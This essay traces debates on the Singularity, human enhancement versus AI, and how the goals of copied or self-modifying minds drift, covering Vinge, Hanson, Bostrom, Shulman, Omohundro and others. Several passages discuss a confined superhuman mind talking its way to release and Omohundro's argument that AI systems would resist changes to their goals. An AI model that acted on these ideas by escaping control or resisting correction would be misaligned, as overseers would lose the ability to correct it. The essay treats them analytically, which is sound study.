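
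Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity, a point at which our old models stop working, and he expected very fast change after it. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which has to test each design in the world. People can imagine what would happen instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring a similar jump in speed.

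In 2003 Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or more than a century. A soft takeoff would leave time for generations of intermediate beings. In a hard takeoff, anyone not enhanced before it began would have no time to become so.

### Whether improving people is the easier road

Vinge popularised the contrast between AI and intelligence amplification, and he thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so adding to a working mind ought to be easier than building one from scratch. Someone starting from scratch must first work out what we really are and then build a machine that is all of that. He offered precedents from biology, which he admitted were conjectural, such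 as the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive that grew as crystals. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Evolution produced brains that can see, talk and plan at a human level, but it has never produced the goal here, a mind above that level. The brain also didn't evolve to be upgraded, as Vinge's own examples show. He thought that adding a fast connection alongside the existing senses would be vastly harder than using an existing nerve, and that simply pushing a grid of receivers into a brain would not work. So he suggested having the grid in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and trying this on animals. Researchers would need to know a lot about how brains develop, which is much of the knowledge that amplification was supposed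 to let them skip. They would also wait months or years for each result, while a programmer can often test a change the same afternoon.

A well-known reply to the claim that AI builders must first work out what we are compares AI to flight. In remarks quoted by Mind Matters (2022), the physicist Max Tegmark expects people to find it easier to build human-level intelligence from scratch than to understand exactly how the brain works, just as an aeroplane is much easier to build than a mechanical bird. He had used the same comparison in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and in 2011 the German company Festo showed a robotic gull that could take off and fly by beating its wings.

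The comparison with aeroplanes answers only part of Vinge's argument. He proposed amplifying human intelligence, which is more like fitting an engine to a live goose than building a mechanical bird. The history of flight gives that approach even less support, since people did not learn to fly by improving birds. However, flight may be an unusually easy case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that there are many ways to do it, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Still, the aeroplane shows that engineers can match a natural ability without copying the animal that has it. If the same is true of intelligence, building AI may be much easier than understanding the brain, and Vinge's premise fails.

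Amplification is also hard to separate from AI. Vinge's suggested projects included programs that let a person's intuition guide a computer search, chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and network access that did not tie people to a desk. (He later found that Good had proposed such chess teams in 1965.) Most of the improvement in projects like these comes from the computer. As it gets better, the person may add less, until the team is effectively just an AI. Amplification stays ahead of separate AI only as long as people contribute something the machine lacks.

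By September 1998 Vinge no longer thought amplification was the most likely outcome. He ranked the possibilities in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, during a debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, made of many small linked processors. The second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humans and their machines are merging into a global superorganism.

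Vinge called such betting foolish, and he ranked the scenarios by likelihood, not ease. He also thought amplification might develop slowly and then take off. Still, if one route is much easier than another, people should usually complete it first, so the ranking fits badly with his 1993 argument. It also counts against the proposal's claim about order, because the transition is over almost at once in the scenario he ranked first, and there are no posthumans in the second.

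### Why the intermediate stage is easier to picture

Anyone can imagine an enhanced person by starting from their own mind and changing one thing, such as how much they remember. Everything else stays the same, so they already know most of what that person's life is like. Vinge did something similar in a 1998 reply to critics, where he described a superhuman whose self-aware part is no greater than a human's but whose intuition is extraordinarily good. This creature coordinates vast amounts of information unconsciously, and a quite ordinary conscious part makes the decisions. Vinge called this "fairly imaginable", since most of what goes on in our own minds is unconscious too. But we can picture only the conscious part of such a mind, which receives the right answers, and not the unconscious work that produces them.

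Speed is another easy change to imagine. Vinge used it to dispute the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of helpful advice that would also lead to release. Vinge called such a fast mind weakly superhuman, the counterpart of Bostrom's weak superintelligence.

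Vinge couldn't say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He used the example of a speeded-up dog, as Bostrom later did, but allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog first might give a different result. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

A dog's mind is a good example of one that more speed would not much improve, but it doesn't show that any mind is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. In the 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions.

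Vinge was more specific about what might make strongly superhuman beings strange. They would exchange thoughts over connections far faster than speech or writing, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and let their self-awareness grow or shrink to suit the problem. These descriptions are easy to understand, but such a life is hard to imagine from the inside, because we normally do that by taking one person's point of view, and here there may be no single person.

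Storytellers have the same difficulty. Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans. In 2003 he added that writers had ways to rule out superhuman machines or keep them away from the plot. One of his own was the "Slow Zone", a region in his novels where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years. The hero of his 1966 story *Bookworm, Run!* is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised only to human intelligence, a level readers can still follow.

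A story usually needs a character whose aims the reader understands and who might fail. A cyborg or a robot with a roughly human mind can be that character, but a being that foresees the whole plot from the start is very hard to use. This helps explain why fiction has so many cyborgs and so few convincing posthumans. The difficulty comes from what readers and plots need, though, so it might still be possible to study a mind that a novelist can't use.

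### The 1998 debate

Hanson had organised the debate because conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and anyone on the mailing list could then join the discussion from 6 to 20 September. Under questioning, Vinge reduced his position to two points, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall, though he said his intuition still favoured the strong version.

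Finney (1998), a programmer, examined the popular comparison that posthumans are to us as we are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether the model of the world built into their behaviour works when applied to people. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the people they avoid are trying to catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for a long time. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans at our own level of understanding, without coming close to grasping their thoughts.

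This is a good reply to anyone who says that we can know nothing about posthumans, but it is less comforting as a guide to survival. Fleas and cockroaches are the insects that did well, and plenty of other species have died out because their behaviour had not prepared them for what people did. The successful species also got their models through natural selection, over many generations in which the individuals with worse models died. Humans dealing with posthumans might not have many generations to learn.

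Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, complained that he couldn't tell what Vinge was claiming. He noted that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge seemed to expect the same change within a few years. Hanson restated the reasoning about faster simulations as the testable claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that processors had sped up enormously over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

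Finney answered that computers might need to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that their share of the world's total thinking was still tiny. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered, its growth implied a doubling about every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario. His own model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), suggested that the economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. On that schedule, there could be several generations of enhanced people before any superintelligent posthumans.

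Hanson eventually gave up, remarking that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. That is a little unfair, because Vinge did offer signs to watch for, including lasting technological unemployment. Another was a shift in software from deterministic engineering towards biological methods, which might leave the most powerful systems best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Today's large neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit that description fairly well. But the signs concern whether a Singularity is coming, so they don't answer Hanson's question about how fast things would move afterwards.

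Damien Sullivan, another participant, thought superhumans already existed. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of work by other people. Language, money, writing and law let people form large organisations, break them up and recombine them, much as linked minds do in science fiction. Sullivan expected direct connections between brains to transform life for individuals but change rather little above the individual level.

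If Sullivan is right, we have lived beside superhuman beings for centuries and can describe them quite well. But a company is a poor test of whether we could understand posthumans, because it is made of people. For each part of a 747, there is usually someone who understands it and can explain it to the others. A strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that no human could follow, even one part at a time. Companies do show that superhuman ability alone does not put a being beyond our understanding.

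Michael Lorrey suggested that the Singularity is more like a horizon, which moves away as the observer advances. As people became more intelligent, they would see further ahead and would always think of themselves as merely human. If so, intermediate beings might be able to picture posthumans even though we cannot. Vinge agreed that augmented people might adapt to the change easily, but he disliked the word "horizon" because it implies that the same person exists before and after the change. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child through continuous growth, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved on to better things.

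### Ease of imagining and likelihood

Two lines of research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman give reasons not to expect enhanced humans to come first merely because we can clearly picture how that would happen.

In *Availability* (1973), they showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. Another of their problems depended on imagination instead of memory. They asked how many different committees can be formed from ten people. For committees of two the median guess was about 70, and for committees of eight it was about 20. The correct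 answers are equal, because each choice of two people to serve leaves out exactly eight:

$$\binom{10}{2} = \binom{10}{8} = 45.$$

Small committees are easier to make up in one's head, so people think there are more of them.

Tversky and Kahneman studied the effect of added detail in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another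 estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations.

Stories about enhancement can be persuasive in the same way. Suppose that parents select embryos for intelligence, the children become outstanding scientists, they connect their brains to computers, the connections make them cleverer still, and they design the first posthuman. Each step makes the next seem natural. But if each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. "A laboratory builds a superhuman AI" is a duller story with no characters to care about, but it covers many possible futures because it leaves open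 how the laboratory does it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, later complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people begin discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though these films were cases from history. An author chooses one course of events because it makes a good story, whereas a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Even people who know that a film is invented may take it as their starting point and then adjust too little. His warning applies to cyborgs as much as to killer robots. It also counts against reading too much into Vinge's opaque wall, because a shortage of good stories about posthumans is no more evidence that we cannot understand them than a vivid story is evidence that they are coming.

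None of this makes the intermediate stage unlikely. Things that differ little from the present are easier to picture, and some are also easier to build, so what is easy to picture will sometimes also be likely. But the evidence that it is likely is then how little has to be built, and someone would have to show separately that implants or gene selection need little building.

### Why enhancement was not clearly safer

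Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, because it lets people take part in the change themselves. After going through his list of projects, he was sure only that they deserved attention and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", a worry much like Bernal's. Sharing the benefits more widely might not remove the worry, since Vinge noted that some people would find it a nightmare even if the Internet woke up together with all of humanity.

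Another problem with enhancing humans was inherited aggression. Vinge thought that millions of years of evolution had led humans to see competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one that had grown around "fang and talon". But a mind without aggression may still lack goodwill. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, for example, would kill people without hostility towards them. Evolution also gave humans affection and sympathy. An enhanced person would start with both the aggression and the sympathy, while a new kind of mind might start with neither, so the argument does not clearly favour either approach.

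Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, looked for gentler kinds of competition that posthumans might adopt. Bacteria compete and eat one another, but they also swap genes across very different types, so the losers' solutions often survive. When a business fails, its knowledge can pass to other companies and very few people die. Vinge imagined a network of billions of minds competing in this way, merging to solve a hard problem and separating afterwards. He admitted that this would undermine the idea of a lasting self. The examples are also less comforting than he suggests. Individual bacteria die in enormous numbers while their genes live on, and employees survive a bankruptcy because they have lives outside the company. Minds that were themselves merged and broken up would not have that protection.

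Vinge then asked what would happen if everything went as well as possible. Humans would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would soften whatever injustice occurred. They would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even letting them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. People could live for as long as the universe lasted. But Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would have to grow to go on living, and Vinge asked how it would relate to its former self once it had become great enough and looked back: "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

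He left this as a question, and the answer is not obviously "none". Many adults are fond of the children they used to be, although they no longer want the same things. But the change from child to adult is small compared with the one Vinge had in mind. Unaltered people would also be in a weaker position than the grown mind's earlier self, because the mind would not remember having been them. It would treat them kindly only if it felt sympathy for them, and that sympathy might fade as it grew.

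Vinge suggested only one thing that might replace that sympathy, a rule he remembered from Good but could not trace: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He loved the idea, but most of his friends didn't believe in it, and he admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. A posthuman would have a selfish reason to follow the rule only if it expected to meet something more powerful that would know and care how it had behaved.

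## 1994 to 2014: how the goals of changed minds could move away from ours

Vinge had asked whether a mind that kept growing could still feel for the person it once was, but he did not explain what would make that feeling fade. Over the next two decades, other writers described two processes that could do so. In one, minds with some goals copy themselves more than minds with others, so the population's goals change even if no individual's do. In the other, a single mind alters itself many times and loses a little of what it cared about each time.

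### Selection among copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), four years before his debate with Vinge, Hanson worked out the consequences of copying minds. He starts from an impression, formed during nine years of AI research, that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be extraordinarily hard. If so, people might copy a brain into a computer before they could write an equivalent program. He compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

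An upload could then produce a trained adult copy of itself as fast as factories could supply the hardware. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having more of herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages will cover its costs. The copy can even start out in debt for its own brain and body and pay this off over time. She has no reason to stop while contract lawyers earn more than the least she would accept, so the copies multiply until pay falls to that level. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough to produce this result, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of the same upload.

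In this scenario, values shift without anyone changing her mind. Uploads who would hate to live on low wages make fewer copies, so their values become rarer. Hanson expects the values that spread to include a different attitude to death. Suppose a copy could take on a venture that would probably fail, and then be unable to pay for its hardware and stop running. Most people would call that dying. An upload who thought it no worse than forgetting a party because she had been drunk would take more of these risks, and her lineage would profit from the few that succeeded. The wish for children would become rarer, because a child's brain takes years to train and an adult copy can start work at once.

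Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would become numerous for a while, but would then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Selection would eventually favour uploads whose values led them to earn the highest long-term return, and they would take leisure only when it increased that return.

Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has some goal, and that this group grows 5 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. At the start there is one member of the group for every 99 other people, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. The group makes up half the population when the ratio reaches one:

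$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.05^{\,n} = 1, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.05} \approx 94 \text{ generations.}$$

For humans, 94 generations of 25 years each would take about 2,350 years, roughly the time since Aristotle. Hanson describes uploads that run about 260 times as fast as a brain. If each of them made its next copies after one year of its own experience, 94 generations would take four and a half months. If only one upload in a million held the goal at first, the same result would take about 283 generations, only three times as many.

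The calculation assumes that the advantage stays at 5 per cent as the group grows, which may be wrong if its members compete mainly with one another for the same jobs. It also assumes that every copy inherits the goal. If one copy in twenty lost it each generation, the growth factor would fall to about $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, and the group would shrink. Human parents pass on their values much less reliably than that. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. He concedes that small groups like this might eventually dominate, but the rest of the world changes much faster. Uploads would overcome both slow reproduction and unreliable inheritance, because they reproduce quickly and their copies begin with exactly the same values.

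At first, though, selection could only choose among values that uploaded people already had. Most uploads would resemble the few volunteers most willing to work hard for little, so their society would be odd but still human. After that, values could shift only as fast as uploads changed with age or adapted to hardship, unless someone deliberately altered them. Hanson thought investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay a loan. He also considered experiments that used drugs or torture on copies and could be rerun from the same starting point. He didn't recommend this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

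Hanson was fairly cheerful about the outcome. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so ordinary people who owned shares could stop working and keep getting richer. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". His forecast that uploads would come first now looks wrong, since AI systems do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the selection argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because it applies to any mind that others can copy, including an AI.

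### What competition could remove, and Bostrom's remedy

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition like this could end badly. In one, minds stay conscious but give up almost everything that makes life enjoyable. Music, jokes, games and friendship take time that a competitor could spend working. Humans may have evolved some of these habits partly to show off their wits and health, and minds that could prove their abilities more directly would not need them for that.

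In his other scenario, uploads buy ready-made modules to do more and more of their thinking, much as a company hires another firm to run its payroll. Standard modules work together better than the parts of one quirky individual, so the individual gradually disappears. Eventually the economy may produce marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Competition would preserve consciousness if minds need it to think productively, but otherwise might remove it to save resources. Nobody knows whether minds need it.

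One person cannot solve this by refusing to compete, because people who refuse lose ground to those who don't. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a global policy could work, and that it would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. It could tax the minds that do nothing but compete and subsidise those living in ways we value, without having to ban competition. In the example above, removing just under 5 per cent of the faster group's growth each generation would hold it at 1 per cent indefinitely.

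The policy would have to apply everywhere and never lapse, so that no rival could ignore it. But then nobody outside the singleton's control would be left to correct it. A country with terrible policies may lose people and money to its neighbours, but a singleton would face no such pressure. The remedy replaces a gradual loss of values with the risk that whoever sets the rules chooses badly. People would also have to take that risk early, before competition had filled the world with minds that saw no reason to give up their advantage.

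### Copies that act as one organism

The researcher Carl Shulman thought that copying might make a singleton easier to create. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), he used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), he extended the idea to other intelligent software and compared such groups with social insects.

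A superorganism would be very productive because its members would consent to being deleted, whereas emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. Its managers could save the state of an emulation at its sharpest, when it was rested and absorbed in its work. Whenever a short job came up, they would start a copy from that state and delete it afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The managers could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

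Some people may already hold views that would suit them to this life. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An emulation who agreed might see deletion as no worse than losing an evening's memories. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if copies could carry on her projects.

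Shulman expected superorganisms to win in the market and in war. He imagined two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about themselves. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. For the individuals, striking first would mean a 90 per cent chance of death. The superorganisms could replace the lost members with new copies, and might regard the casualties as routine.

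The same technique could stop goal drift. Copies normally grow apart as they have different experiences, but a superorganism could replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its loyalties changed. A government could then staff its army, civil service and police with billions of officials who all had the same motives, enough to assign one to every resident. Shulman thought such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or create a permanent totalitarian state. Because copying could preserve bad goals as easily as good ones, he wanted people to choose and test the earliest emulations very carefully.

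Hanson disagrees in a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that organisms and small teams often share values closely while nations and species do not, which he takes as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. He thinks property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it no longer earned enough to support itself. He also objects that a system built on brief copies of one emulation would innovate less. Copies that worked on different tasks would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind.

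Hanson's reply weakens the case for a single superorganism that takes over the world. It leaves more of the argument about saved states intact, but shows a drawback of using them. An official who restarts every morning from the same state will never become corrupt, but will never get better at the job from experience either. Any group that wants its members to learn has to accept some risk that their goals will change.

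### Why a rational mind would protect its goals

A mind that controlled its own design might refuse to let its goals change at all. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro lists goal protection among the tendencies he expects in advanced AI systems of any design, unless something counteracts them. He explains his reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008.

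Omohundro's argument begins with inconsistent preferences. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles and never be satisfied. An opponent can also make money from them, for instance by charging for each leg of the trip. Omohundro expects a system that examines and improves itself to remove such weaknesses. He expects it to end up behaving as though it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and choosing whatever makes the expected number highest.

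Omohundro then imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants it to love burning them. The agent refuses because it judges the proposal by its present goals, which make a future spent burning books dreadful. It would refuse even if its future self would be perfectly happy. The same reasoning applies to almost any final goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting the number stored in its utility function to be zero. It might run short of memory and delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. Or it might change its goals as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Shulman. An agent that came to value revenge for its own sake, and could prove this to others, would be a less attractive target. He considers the first two exceptions unlikely. The third could matter in a world with many competing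 minds, because it gives even a perfectly rational agent a reason to become more vindictive.

If Omohundro is right, his argument counts against the proposal's claim that goals may shift as abilities grow, because more capable minds should be better at noticing and preventing threats to their goals. An enhanced person who started with human goals would keep them. The danger would come from machines that started with terrible goals and kept them.

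But an agent can want to protect its goals and still fail. Omohundro warns that a self-improving system could make a change that subtly alters its goals, so he expects it to study itself carefully first. Larger improvements are harder to check, because the system has to assess the design of a successor more intelligent than itself.

### The pacifist and the pills

In an example by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, the agent knows exactly what each change will do and makes it anyway. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, just as Omohundro's book-lover would. Then someone offers him the same money for a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still extremely unlikely to hurt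 anyone, and a million dollars given to charity could save lives. So he takes the pill, and then someone offers him another million to take another one.

Gandhi may plan to stop after five pills, because he trusts himself to remain a pacifist at 95 per cent but no lower. However, the 95 per cent version of him decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every version accepts a successor slightly more violent than itself, Gandhi ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

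Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit before he starts. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an arbitrary point that people treat as special. Gandhi has to set it early because the 95 per cent version of him would rather set the limit at 90.

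A fully far-sighted Gandhi would avoid the trap even without the friend, because he would see that the first pill leads to the last and treat the whole series as one decision. He should then refuse, although he would also give up the first five million dollars. So the example is consistent with Omohundro's argument, but it shows how demanding that argument is. The agent has to foresee how its later selves will choose, or have some way to bind them. The patient in Moravec's *After Life* has a good reason for each alteration but does neither.

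Small losses also add up quickly. If each change preserves 99 per cent of a mind's goals, 100 changes preserve about 37 per cent, while changes that preserve 99.9 per cent leave about 90:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Making each change ten times more faithful mostly buys time, because after 1,000 changes at 99.9 per cent the figure is back to 37.

These percentages represent goals as a single quantity, which obscures some important differences. A person who kept 37 out of 100 concerns at full strength and lost the rest might be a fanatic, while someone who kept all 100 at 37 per cent strength might only be listless.

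Another assumption of the model is that a mind never regains what it loses. If changes pushed a mind's goals in random directions, some would undo others, and 100 equal steps would typically leave it about ten steps from where it began. Alexander's pills all push the same way because someone is paying for changes in that direction. Competition could also push real minds in one direction if the alterations that earned a mind the most also made it slightly more ruthless. Selection among minds and change within one mind would then reinforce each other.

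Finally, the losses compound only if each version compares the next one with itself. A mind that kept a copy of the original could compare every new version with the original and reject any that had moved too far. This is roughly how Shulman's saved states work. People who took a series of drugs or implants would have no such copy, only their memories, their diaries and the opinions of friends who had not changed. These are useful but hard to compare exactly.

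### Minds with no single goal

Unlike Omohundro's agent, humans may have no utility function to protect. The Brussels cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). He says that evolution gave organisms many "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Each selector stands in for natural selection by ruling out a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Human selectors range from hormones to social norms, and no part of the brain combines their outputs into one score.

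An organism's concerns often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint and remembers the diet only afterwards. Someone walks calmly through the woods because their curiosity outweighs their fear, until a twig cracks and the fear becomes stronger. Omohundro would call some of these inconsistencies weaknesses, but Heylighen thinks they make organisms robust, because competing concerns keep an organism from taking any one aim to extremes.

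If Heylighen is right, people have a harder time protecting their goals than Omohundro's agent does. They can't fully protect a final goal from change if what they want depends on a shifting balance among many mechanisms, most of them unconscious. A change to the body could alter that balance, and so shift their goals, without anybody intending it, as some patients with brain implants have found (see a later section). But a mind with many concerns is less likely to lose them all at once, and those that survive may keep the others in check.

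Heylighen goes further and argues that an AI devoted to one goal could not deal with the real world, because it would have to evaluate too many possible futures. In his chess example, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns gives $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. But chess is a poor example, because computers whose only aim is to win have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible games and use rules of thumb to tell which positions look promising. Those rules all serve the aim of winning, so a mind can rely on thousands of local preferences and still have a single final goal. Heylighen also argues that today's language models absorb human values from human writing and have no drive to preserve themselves, a claim that later experiments on AI goals test more directly.

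The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had objected to the single-goal picture eleven years earlier. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of reward-maximising systems for dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as open-ended development, in which a mind keeps reorganising itself along with its surroundings and outgrowing what it was. Goertzel finds the future less alarming on this view. It makes a machine that turns everything into paperclips less likely, but a mind that continually outgrows itself will probably outgrow some of its goals, including any concern for people that its makers gave it.

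### Agar on where to stop, and Roden on separation

In *Humanity's End* (2010) and a later book, the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. Blackford's article *Destiny and Desire* (2021) gives Agar's examples. Radical enhancement would mean dramatically exceeding Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A genetic change that made someone about as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate.

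Agar stops there because of what he calls species-relativism, the view that an experience can be valuable for members of one species and worthless for members of another. A posthuman might love its life, but that would not give humans a reason to want such a life, just as a bat's enjoyment of insects gives us no reason to eat them. Bostrom, by contrast, describes human nature as a "work-in-progress" that people can learn to reshape.

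Asking enhanced people whether they are glad they did it would not settle the dispute because, as Blackford points out, radical enhancement would change the standards by which they judged it. The 90 per cent Gandhi is also content with his choice. But Agar's readers judge by the values they have now, and it isn't obvious why those should be decisive. Blackford thinks we may have no alternative to choosing by our present values. He adds that these values include some openness to change, which is how people manage ordinary decisions that will alter what they care about. He doubts, though, that this openness is enough for a change as drastic as radical enhancement.

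Blackford sees some reason to proceed in small steps instead of all at once, but Gandhi also took small steps in the thought experiment. Going slowly helps if people pause to check the results, can reverse them, and judge them partly by their original standards. If each group of enhanced people decides on the next step by its own new standards, small steps may only make the change harder to notice. Agar's boundary at roughly the human maximum could serve as a Schelling fence. It is somewhat arbitrary, but people can recognise it, and they could agree to it before anyone has much to gain by crossing it.

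David Roden defines posthumans by their relation to human society instead of their abilities. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he describes a system that includes biological humans and everything that depends on them or serves their purposes, such as languages, farm animals, factories and software. A descendant of this system becomes posthuman when some technical change causes it to stop belonging to the system and lets it pursue its own ends. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. He uses "descendant" broadly, so a robot would qualify as well as a modified child.

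By this definition, a vastly superhuman AI that did only what people used it for would not be posthuman, but a fairly stupid robot that escaped and supported itself might be. The claim about goals is therefore partly a matter of definition, since anything still working for humans is not posthuman. Roden doubts that we can know in advance what disconnected beings would value. He thinks we could find out only by making or becoming them, which would be too late to help much in deciding whether to do so.

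The definition is useful mainly because it draws attention to a mind's dependence on people. A mind that needs people to supply its electricity or repair its hardware has a reason to keep them alive, whatever its final goals are. Stapledon's Great Brains were vulnerable to the Third Men only while the Third Men delivered their food. Many kinds of goal drift might therefore do little visible harm until the drifting minds could manage without people.

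### De Garis's war

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected people to start fighting over superhuman machines before the machines did anything. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicts a split over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), godlike machines trillions of times more capable than a brain. Goertzel agrees with him that the universe's matter and energy would allow minds far beyond ours. De Garis calls the people who want to build artilects Cosmists, because they see it as humanity's cosmic destiny. Their opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects might treat humans as we treat insects. The Terrans would be willing to kill the Cosmists to prevent this, and would have to attack while they could still win. De Garis thought that with late 21st-century weapons the war could kill billions.

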